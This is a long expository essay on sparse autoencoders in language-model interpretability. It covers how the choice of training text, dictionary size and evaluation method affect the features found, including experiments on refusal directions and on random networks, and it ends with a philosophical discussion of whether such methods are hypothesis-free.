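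The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which lacked latents for many London boroughs, were more likely to have a latent for a concept the more often it appeared in the text. The researchers who trained them checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appeared frequently almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so this frequency was slightly below one in 12 million. If the pattern continues, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

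The text used to train these SAEs closely resembled the model's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE text or in the model's data mattered more. An SAE can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Concepts that never appear apart

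If two features always occur together at the same strengths, a single latent pointing along the sum of their directions reconstructs both perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

Whether two features always occur together depends on the training text. In a collection of medical exam questions, "medicine" and "exam question" might both be present on nearly every token. If their strengths hardly varied, the SAE would not need a latent for either, because the constant c in its decoder could supply both. An SAE also trained on history exams and medical journals could separate the two features.

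Features that co-occur only some of the time can also cause problems. The recovery guarantee that *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives for its own training algorithm holds only while the co-occurrence of features stays below a critical level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the sign of a correlation can also determine which way a latent tilts. Because correlations come from the text, two collections of text could tilt the same latent in opposite directions.

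### One refusal direction, two collections of text

A 2024 experiment clearly showed the effect of the training text. A team trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One SAE learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The team also put the Pile texts into the model's chat format, so the format alone cannot explain the results.

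On the usual measures, each SAE did moderately better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web SAE explained 75%. On web text, the chat SAE explained 74% and the web SAE explained 81%.

The team then tested the SAEs on a direction that earlier research had linked to a chat model's refusals. To find it, they averaged the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Because they found this direction without using an SAE, they could check the SAEs against it. In each SAE, they ranked the latents by how differently they responded to the two kinds of instruction, took the top k, and found the weighted sum of their directions closest to the refusal direction.

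The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's top two latents responded at the end of harmful requests, and its third at the end of harmless ones. The web SAE's top latent often responded at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The team suspected that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile for the web SAE to learn a latent for them, whereas general mentions of harm were common.

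They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed it better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text.

The team studied one small model and one type of SAE, and trained a single SAE for each combination of model and text. Dictionaries also vary with the random seed, so repeating the experiment might give a different gap, although this one is large. A researcher who had only the SAE trained on web text might have concluded that Qwen has no compact representation of refusal.

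### Changing the text and changing the model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text. Switching the test text to conversations added about 5% unexplained variance. Also switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

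The Qwen models were an exception, since neither change made much difference. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. That could explain why the base and chat models were similar, but it less clearly explains why changing the text had little effect, because the SAEs had still learned from general text.

They also tried to rebuild the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from a base model's SAE. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with that direction. A weighted sum of 64 latents reached 0.51 and still left 74% of the squared error. This fits the Qwen result, in which the web SAE also spread refusal over many latents. But they allowed only positive weights and considered only latents that were more active on harmful prompts, so a search without these limits might have come closer.

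Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and does not create new ones. When they chose the 64 latents by the base model's responses to the same prompts, only 5 of them stayed the same, and the similarity fell to 0.34. They have good evidence that latents activate at different times, but an SAE trained only on base-model activations could not have learned a feature that exists only in the chat model. Such features could account for part of the extra unexplained variance. SAEs trained on the chat models with conversations left about 9% less variance unexplained, despite having a quarter as many training tokens.

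### Choosing text for its subject

If general text leaves out the concepts a researcher needs, the researcher can train on text that contains them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, did this for medicine. They used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers to train JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, then compared them with general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

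O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. A linear function of the activation predicted less of this error for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer linear features. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires, and that researchers should reconsider general-purpose SAEs.

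Restricting the training text to medicine renews the hope of a complete list of concepts, at least for that subject, but the list depends on what counts as medicine. About 94% of the 195,000 examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. Every example had the same structure so that the SAE would not need latents for the format. That leaves more latents for medical concepts, but features that matter mainly in doctors' notes or conversations with patients could still be missing. The medical SAEs also explained more variance than Gemma Scope, which is unsurprising because only they specialised in this kind of text.

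A researcher can also build the training text around a particular concept. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small set of examples and used a search system to find similar passages in a large general corpus. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of text, then trained an existing SAE further on that text. Its latents covered more rare physics terms than those of an SAE further trained on the whole corpus. In another test, five short biographies were enough to guide the search.

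Muhamed and colleagues fairly describe the method as both unsupervised and targeted, since no label in the loss marks a passage as physics. But the researcher has supplied examples of the concept, and the search system has filled the training text with more of them. Training a probe also starts with examples of a concept, but it produces one direction for that concept, while training the SAE produces a whole dictionary that is now more likely to include it.

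Choosing text in this way builds an expectation about content into the method, whereas a sparsity penalty constrains only the form of the parts. When a researcher has chosen text full of physics, a large number of physics latents in the dictionary is only weak evidence that much of the network deals with physics.

The latents can still be informative. The chat SAE was trained without labels marking which conversations contained harmful requests, yet it learned latents that separated those conversations from harmless ones. It could do so only because the model's activations already differed between the two. The choice of text made this difference common enough for the SAE to learn latents for it.

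Better-chosen text does not always solve the problem, either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2, including prompts disguised in ways the detector had not seen. Their original SAEs were trained on general text in a chat format. Retraining them on real conversations helped, as did training the existing SAEs further, but the further training closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and ordinary linear probes. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' text made no significant difference. Missing text therefore explained only part of the SAEs' poor results.

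Text also matters when researchers decide what a latent represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 SAEs for latents that showed whether a question could be answered. On other datasets, these latents ranged from almost random to better than probes on the residual stream. A latent that seems to represent a concept in one dataset may represent something narrower that happens to occur with the concept there.

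### Text that the model writes itself

Another approach is to train the SAE on text the model generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the start-of-text token and let it continue. They then trained TopK SAEs on the output, using about 100 million tokens for most models. They reasoned that outside text can include material a model hasn't learned to handle, and that an SAE trained on it might learn patterns that misrepresent the model.

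Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 1.4B had no instruction training. For Pythia 2.8B, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the model had written, and 13–22% when trained on three collections of instructions. When trained on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B, they shared 23%. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had almost no advantage over two of the three instruction collections.

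Ordinary web text did better than instruction data. In all five models tested on the Pile, SAEs trained on it agreed more across seeds than those trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues think the web collections were varied enough to cover what the models had learned. The generated texts also began with a limited range of tokens, which for Gemma 2B included only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

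The generated text did better on other measures. In five of seven models, training on it led to fewer "fake features", which is what Cho and colleagues call latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. It also gave the best results in 12 of 18 classification tests. Cho and colleagues did not check whether individual latents were interpretable.

With this method, researchers don't have to choose an outside corpus, but they still have to choose how to sample from the model. Without a prompt, a model will mostly generate text to which it assigns high probability. If that text rarely includes harmful requests, a refusal feature will rarely activate on it too.

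### How much text is enough?

Adding more text from the same source may not make the choice of text less important. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to its final level with 25 million tokens or fewer. Other measures, such as how well automatic explanations predicted a latent's activity, rose or fell with more data, depending on the SAE.

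The latents themselves took longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues compared each smaller run with the 500-million-token SAE, using Paulo and Belrose's two matchings and similarity threshold of 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
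| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one such pair, the first latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the second responded to mathematical formatting. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe also occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the starting weights rather than the data.

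Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on a random sample approaches the one trained on the full data as both datasets grow, under four conditions. The features must be identifiable, training must approach the best solution, the average loss on each sample must approach its true average, and both SAEs must have the same objective, including the same weighting of inputs. SAEs trained on two different collections of text don't meet the last condition. With more data, each would come closer to the best dictionary for its own collection, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to come closer to each other.

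Even within one collection, the rule for choosing activations affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million tokens, farthest-point sampling chose activations that were on average 29% longer than those in the full data. It gave better automatic interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling gave better reconstruction, so a researcher has to decide which measure matters more.

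### Can broader text and larger dictionaries solve this?

Defenders of general-purpose SAEs can reply that these problems come from narrow text and small dictionaries. A broad collection of text does not reflect one researcher's interest in a particular concept, and its variety helps separate features that occur together in narrower text. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts. For example, the larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearby latents in the smallest SAE represented earthquakes.

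Enlarging the SAE works well for moderately rare concepts. Suppose harmful requests occur on one token in a thousand in conversations, and conversations make up 1% of a broad collection of text. The concept then occurs on about one token in 100,000. If the pattern found in Claude 3 Sonnet holds, an SAE would need roughly 100,000 live latents to have an even chance of learning the concept, which is easily feasible.

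Very rare concepts require far more latents and training data. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. If the SAE also needed a thousand examples of each concept to learn it, training would take a trillion tokens. Even that might not be enough if common curved features used up many of the extra latents. Michaud and colleagues raised this possibility but could not settle it.

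How often a concept appears in a broad collection of text also depends on how people gathered it. The best default may be the network's own training data, since the network probably has few features for things that rarely appeared there. But developers often do not publish this data. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, as the refusal experiment shows.

Muhamed and colleagues tested a way to reduce the influence of frequency by changing the average itself. Their tilted loss is

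(1/t) · log(average of exp(t · loss))

where a larger t gives more weight to the inputs with the highest loss. Suppose 99% of tokens have a loss of 0.1 and 1% have a loss of 2. Halving the loss on the rare tokens lowers the ordinary average only from 0.119 to 0.109. With t = 5, the tilted loss falls from 1.08 to 0.23, so training has a much stronger reason to learn what those tokens have in common.

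Focusing training on the inputs an SAE reconstructs worst improved the detection of rare concepts in tests, but gave less precise control over individual ones. Nobody has to name a concept in advance, but the method assumes that these inputs are the ones worth learning about, and some of them may be garbled text.

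## Can readable results show that the assumptions were right?

If an SAE trained this way filled its dictionary with latents for garbled text, anyone who read the examples would notice. Defenders of SAEs can make a similar argument about every assumption covered so far. Many latents respond to something a person recognises, such as base64 text or citations of Supreme Court cases. If activations were not sparse sums of directions, or if the sparsity penalty badly distorted training, the latents should respond to unrelated things instead.

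The strength of this argument depends on how often readable latents would appear if the assumptions were wrong. Suppose 90% of latents are readable when the assumptions are right and 30% are readable when they are wrong. Finding that a randomly chosen latent is readable then triples the odds that the assumptions are right. If 80% are readable even when the assumptions are wrong, the odds rise by only an eighth. Researchers have looked for evidence about how often latents are readable when the assumptions are wrong by training SAEs where there should be little of interest to find.

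### How a language model scores a latent

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to read, so researchers usually leave the reading to language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
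3. Assemble 100 test passages, of which 50 activate the latent at various strengths and 50 do not activate it.
4. Give a second language model the description and ask it which passages activate the latent.
5. Record the share of correct answers, which would be about 0.5 for guessing.

This type of test is called detection. Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders using another type, fuzzing. In fuzzing, the second model judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

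The score depends partly on which prompts and passages researchers choose. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, tried several prompts for the first model, including one for step-by-step reasoning. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* rechecked its scores on randomly chosen text, without the strongest examples. The scores fell significantly, although the latents still beat the alternatives. A description that fits a latent's strongest examples may fit its weaker ones badly.

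### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of scoring to networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents and dictionaries 64 times as long as the activation. They compared five versions of each model:

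- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

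They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For example, two control latents from the first layer scored 0.503 and 0.497. In the smallest model, however, the random networks scored lower than the trained one.

Reconstruction was often similar as well. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs explained about the same share of variance in Pythia-70M before and after the model was trained.

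The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than the larger SAEs did, but its latents scored about as highly as theirs.

### Why random networks score well

One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

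Wx = (WD)z

The strengths stay the same even though the directions have changed. A word that was rare in the text is still rarely present and still has its own direction, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. This explanation fits the control, in which scores fell sharply once tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

Random networks might also create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed sparse sums and Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could describe the two sets of outputs about equally sparsely, although the sparse sums had been much easier to describe before they went through the network. They do not say which explanation matters more in transformers.

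Another explanation is that a latent for a single token can score as highly as one for an abstract idea. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of these results, one commenter points out that SAEs trained on random networks still learn single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. One such latent in Heap and colleagues' examples responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company.

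The discussion also cites an earlier control, in which Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them.

Heap and colleagues found the same difference in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Latents that responded to many different tokens tended to score badly in random networks, but some in trained networks scored well. One of these, for numbers in addresses and other references, scored 0.957.

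These findings show that a readable latent need not correspond to anything the network has learned. The SAE's assumptions could still be true, since the equation suggests that activations in a random network may be sparse linear sums.

Other controls separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 by counting the latents that recur across seeds, even though latents from the random model could still get high detection scores. Heap and colleagues cite research on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because meaningful units such as words are already rare in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

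### Labelled concepts return in the benchmarks

Researchers don't choose between SAEs on readability alone. SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests, also checks whether latents match concepts that people have labelled. In its sparse probing test, researchers take a concept such as positive sentiment and find the latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without it. They then train a classifier on only the top few latents, or just the top one. The concepts include professions, product types, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

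The SAE's loss doesn't include these labels, but they affect which SAEs people use. Korznikov and colleagues chose two of the SAE types they studied partly because those types did well on SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used labelled tasks to check the L0 indicated by their label-free similarity measure.

A benchmark of this kind also favours a certain level of detail. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for French text, while another has separate latents for French news, French fiction and French legal writing. If the test is to detect French with a single latent, the first dictionary will score higher, whichever division is closer to the network's own. A test for legal French would favour the second.

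SAEBench also includes a test of causal editing called RAVEL. Researchers start with a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latents' values on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". They train on examples to determine which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for keeping the others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5.

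### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used these tests to find out how much an SAE's score depends on what it learns. They trained SAEs in which some part stayed random and compared them with ordinary ones. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

| What training could change | Variance explained | Accuracy of one latent in probing | RAVEL score |
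|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Everything, but dictionary directions had to stay within 37 degrees of a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Everything except the dictionary directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the encoder's directions | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents in the SAE with restricted dictionary directions had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

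The probing results support the assumptions well, but with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, even if their directions are random.

The other results are less damaging than they look. Limiting each direction to within 37 degrees of where it started still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that rotates the full 37 degrees can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its starting direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Interpretability scores also depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

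On RAVEL, the SAE with a completely random dictionary did little better than an edit that changed nothing. In a later layer, even the ordinary SAE scored only 0.51. Across all settings, the ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

### A test with four known concepts

A latent can match a labelled concept closely and still be a poor way to control it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also set how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using about 382,000 sentences, and kept 1,007 others for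 testing.

They first measured how well latents matched the labels. Most latents carried information about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier generally needed about ten latents to reach its best accuracy. Ordinary probes matched the concepts much better than SAEs did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training sentences.

Mueller and colleagues then took the latent that best matched each concept, set it to five times its highest value in training, and measured the effect on all the concepts in the model's last layer. The latent for science usually changed other concepts as well as the subject area, so matching a concept was not enough to ensure that a latent changed only that concept. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. With weakly correlated concepts, the average ratio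 for Gemma was 0.25 for ReLU SAEs and 0.45 for TopK SAEs.

These figures are possible even if individual side effects were usually smaller than the intended effect. Voice, tense and sentiment have seven possible values in total, so if the science latent changed each of them a quarter as much as it changed science, it would score only 0.57.

The effects of two latents also added up almost exactly. If one latent raised positive sentiment by 2 units and another raised it by 1, using both raised it by about 3. Two latents can therefore act without interfering with each other even though each affects more than one concept.

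Mueller and colleagues' results count against the idea that if a latent matches a concept, it can be used to control only that concept. They do not show whether the SAE or the network causes the side effects. If Gemma associates science with a neutral tone, changing even a perfect latent for science would also change the sentiment. Setting a latent to five times its highest value may also push the network into states it never normally reaches. The test covered only four concepts and simple sentences, but the researchers knew the correct labels for every sentence.

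### What could count against the assumptions?

Reconstruction error tests whether activations are close to sparse sums of directions from a dictionary of the chosen size. An SAE can fail this test. In Heap and colleagues' control with random token vectors, reconstruction was often far worse than for the other networks. But a low error does not show that the dictionary's directions are correct. In the example of "lion" and words that start with L, the wrong dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly.

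The pattern of the errors can be more informative than their size. Suppose an activation is x = au + bv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only u. The error is then bv = (v · x)v, so a linear function of x predicts it exactly. If an SAE's only fault is missing directions, a linear function of the activation should predict much of its error.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function could predict about half of the error, and that larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. Predictable error suggests that the dictionary is too small or that its training text was too broad, since O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs had less predictable error. The rest could come from curved features, which would count against linearity, or from an encoder that activates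 the wrong latents, and we can't tell which from the error alone.

Another test replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the network's predictions get. This tests whether the part that the SAE leaves out matters to the network, at least on ordinary text. Researchers often compare the result with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 11.0 with zeros and is 3.4 with the reconstructions, the SAE has recovered 95% of the difference. The remaining rise of 0.4 can still be serious, since a smaller rise left Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model predicting only as well as it had at an early stage of its training.

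The substitution test also provides little evidence about individual latents. Minder and colleagues' two crosscoders explained the same share of the difference between two models but attributed it to different latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with restricted dictionary directions sometimes preserved predictions as well as ordinary ReLU SAEs.

Interventions on single latents test a stronger claim, that each latent is a separate part that the network uses. The side effects that Mueller and colleagues found count against this claim. Even successful interventions would not show that the dictionary is complete or unique, because a different dictionary might allow equally good edits.

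With artificial data, researchers know the true features, so they can test whether training finds them. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other SAE types recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

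This was a hard test because the number of active features was a fifth of the number of dimensions, whereas the number of active latents in the Gemma experiments was only about a fourteenth. The results show that training can fail even when activations are sparse linear sums, but they cannot show whether a real network's activations have that form. Researchers can also build artificial data that violates an assumption, as Hindupur and colleagues did with their clusters, to see how an SAE then behaves.

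Researchers can also test the assumptions by working out what they predict. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from the hypothesis that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small SAE with a suitable L0 should learn the most common of these directions, and larger SAEs should keep them and add rarer ones. Finding that most latents disappear as dictionaries grow would count against the hypothesis.

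They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match at all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not assume sparsity, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%. In some hierarchies, such as geography, a general concept became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned at the largest sizes.

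This is better evidence for the linear and sparse assumptions than readability is, because the researchers derived predictions from the assumptions and the results could have contradicted those predictions. It is less clear that the shared latents reflect what the models learned, since text alone can produce sparse structure in a random network. Repeating the comparison on embedding models with random weights would help to distinguish learned structure from structure that comes from the text.

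## Do unsupervised and hypothesis-driven methods differ in degree or in kind?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg were testing a hypothesis when they derived predictions from the idea that activations are sparse sums of directions, but they gave their SAEs no list of concepts to look for. Their study was hypothesis-driven in one sense and unsupervised in another, so whether the two approaches differ in degree or in kind depends partly on what "hypothesis-free" means.

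### Three meanings of "hypothesis-free"

Strictly speaking, a hypothesis-free method makes no assumptions. No SAE or other method that splits activations into parts meets this standard, because many sets of parts fit the same data, and the researcher has to assume something about the parts to choose one set.

In a more modest sense, "unsupervised" means that the method makes no assumption about which concepts the network represents. An SAE's loss meets this standard because it contains no concept labels. Someone who trains a probe for sarcasm must first decide that sarcasm is worth looking for, although the probe can still fail to find it. The choice of training text can reintroduce such an assumption into an SAE.

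"Hypothesis-free" can also mean that a method can find something nobody named in advance, as the SAE of Bricken and colleagues did when it learned a latent for base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. Having no list of concepts is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE in which 50 latents are labeled in advance, with labels such as "French" and "legal writing", and another 4,000 can represent anything. The method assumes 50 concepts but can still find others. A researcher who only measures the length of each activation names no concepts, but can't discover any either.

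SAEs rely on the assumption of sparsity, and they can also return latents that nobody expected. These two facts are compatible, so a critic who cites the first and a defender who cites the second can agree on all the facts and still think they disagree about whether SAEs are hypothesis-free.

### Form and content

Most of the assumptions built into an SAE are about a feature's form, such as that it lies along a direction and is rarely active. A probe's labels are about content, meaning which feature the probe is trained to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a related distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what in the world the information is about. If a network represents French text along some direction, the direction is the vehicle and "French text" is the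 content.

One test of whether an assumption is about form is to ask what would happen if two concepts swapped places. Suppose we reflect every activation with a matrix Q, so that the direction for French moves to where the direction for chemistry was, and the reverse. If we reflect the dictionary D in the same way, the SAE's loss (leaving out the constant c) is

‖Qx − QDz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

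because a reflection doesn't change lengths. The loss has no preference between the two directions, or between the concepts that lie along them. An SAE will treat French and chemistry differently only if they differ in their pattern, such as how often they occur, how strong they are, or which other concepts they occur with. A probe for French treats them differently from the start, and swapping the labels would turn it into a probe for chemistry.

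Assumptions about form can still affect which concepts an SAE finds, because some concepts tend to have forms that it handles badly. For example, if the dictionary has a latent for every species, the L1 penalty favours removing the general "animal" latent, even though nobody designed the SAE to leave that concept out. A researcher using a probe knows exactly which concept the search covers, but one using an SAE can't list such exclusions in advance without knowing how the network represents each concept.

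### The case for a difference of degree

Many philosophers think that all observation is theory-laden, meaning that it depends partly on theory. In 1958, Norwood Russell Hanson asked whether the astronomers Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun moved around the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth moved around the sun, would see the same thing at dawn. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists trained in different traditions see different things when they look at the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* describes growing agreement that theory and observation are entangled, and cites Helen Longino's view that even raw data reflect researchers' choices about what to select and how to organise it.

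Andrews (2023) argues in *The Devil in the Data* that using machine learning in science always involves theory, so it has no special status compared with older kinds of modelling. Andrews is responding to some philosophers who had suggested that machine learning gives science a new kind of knowledge because it works without theory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the argument to interpretability, using SAEs as their example. They point out that, besides assuming sparsity and linearity, SAEs with TopK and JumpReLU encoders discard small values, which works well only if features are seldom both weak and important. They argue that theory enters at every stage, from framing the problem to naming the latents, and that researchers who think they have no theory can easily end up with a wrong one.

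Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, derived in 1969, supports a similar point about classification. It implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if every property counts equally.

There are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups of four texts, such as a French news report, a French novel, a German novel and a Python program. If each group counts as a property that its members share, the two French texts share four properties, because each of the other two texts can be in or out of the group (2² = 4). The French news report and the Python program also share four, by the same calculation. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) argues from this symmetry that similarity is arbitrary unless some properties count for more than others.

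Some of these properties are odd, such as "is either the French news report or the Python program". We usually ignore them, which is already a decision. If the group containing only the two French texts counts three times as much as any other, the French texts score 6 for similarity, while the news report and the program still score 4. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* proposes giving more weight to groups that a shorter computer program can generate, which favours simple properties.

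SAEs have their own weighting, which comes from their assumptions about form. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week in order around a circle in a plane. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose a group of days. A latent that switches on when a linear score passes a threshold can select only days that are next to each other on the circle. That gives seven groups of each size from one to six, plus the empty group and the full one, for a total of 44. These include "Saturday and Sunday" but not "Monday, Wednesday and Friday". If the days also differ along four more dimensions, a threshold can usually select any group, and the rest of the loss determines which one it selects. A probe's labels are a much more direct weighting, since they specify a single group.

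The theorem therefore shows that SAEs and probes both need some prior preference among groupings, but it doesn't show that these preferences differ only in degree.

Many methods are also partly supervised. In a concept bottleneck model, a network must make its predictions through a list of concepts chosen before training. Peng and colleagues explain that human experts chose the concepts in the original version, while more recent versions let a language model propose them. No person involved might have thought of a useful concept, then, but it was still on the list before training began.

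In another mixed method, the labels describe an outcome rather than a concept. To find out what makes people click on news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, kept the latents that best predicted clicks, and asked a language model to describe them. Clicks supervised the choice of latents, but nobody supplied a list of what might attract readers. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods based on topics and short phrases.

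SHIFT, a method from Sam Marks and colleagues, uses human judgement after training. They tested it on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on their gender. A person reads the latents the classifier uses and switches off those that seem to be about gender. The method needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, but the person has to know that gender is the problem. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the success less impressive.

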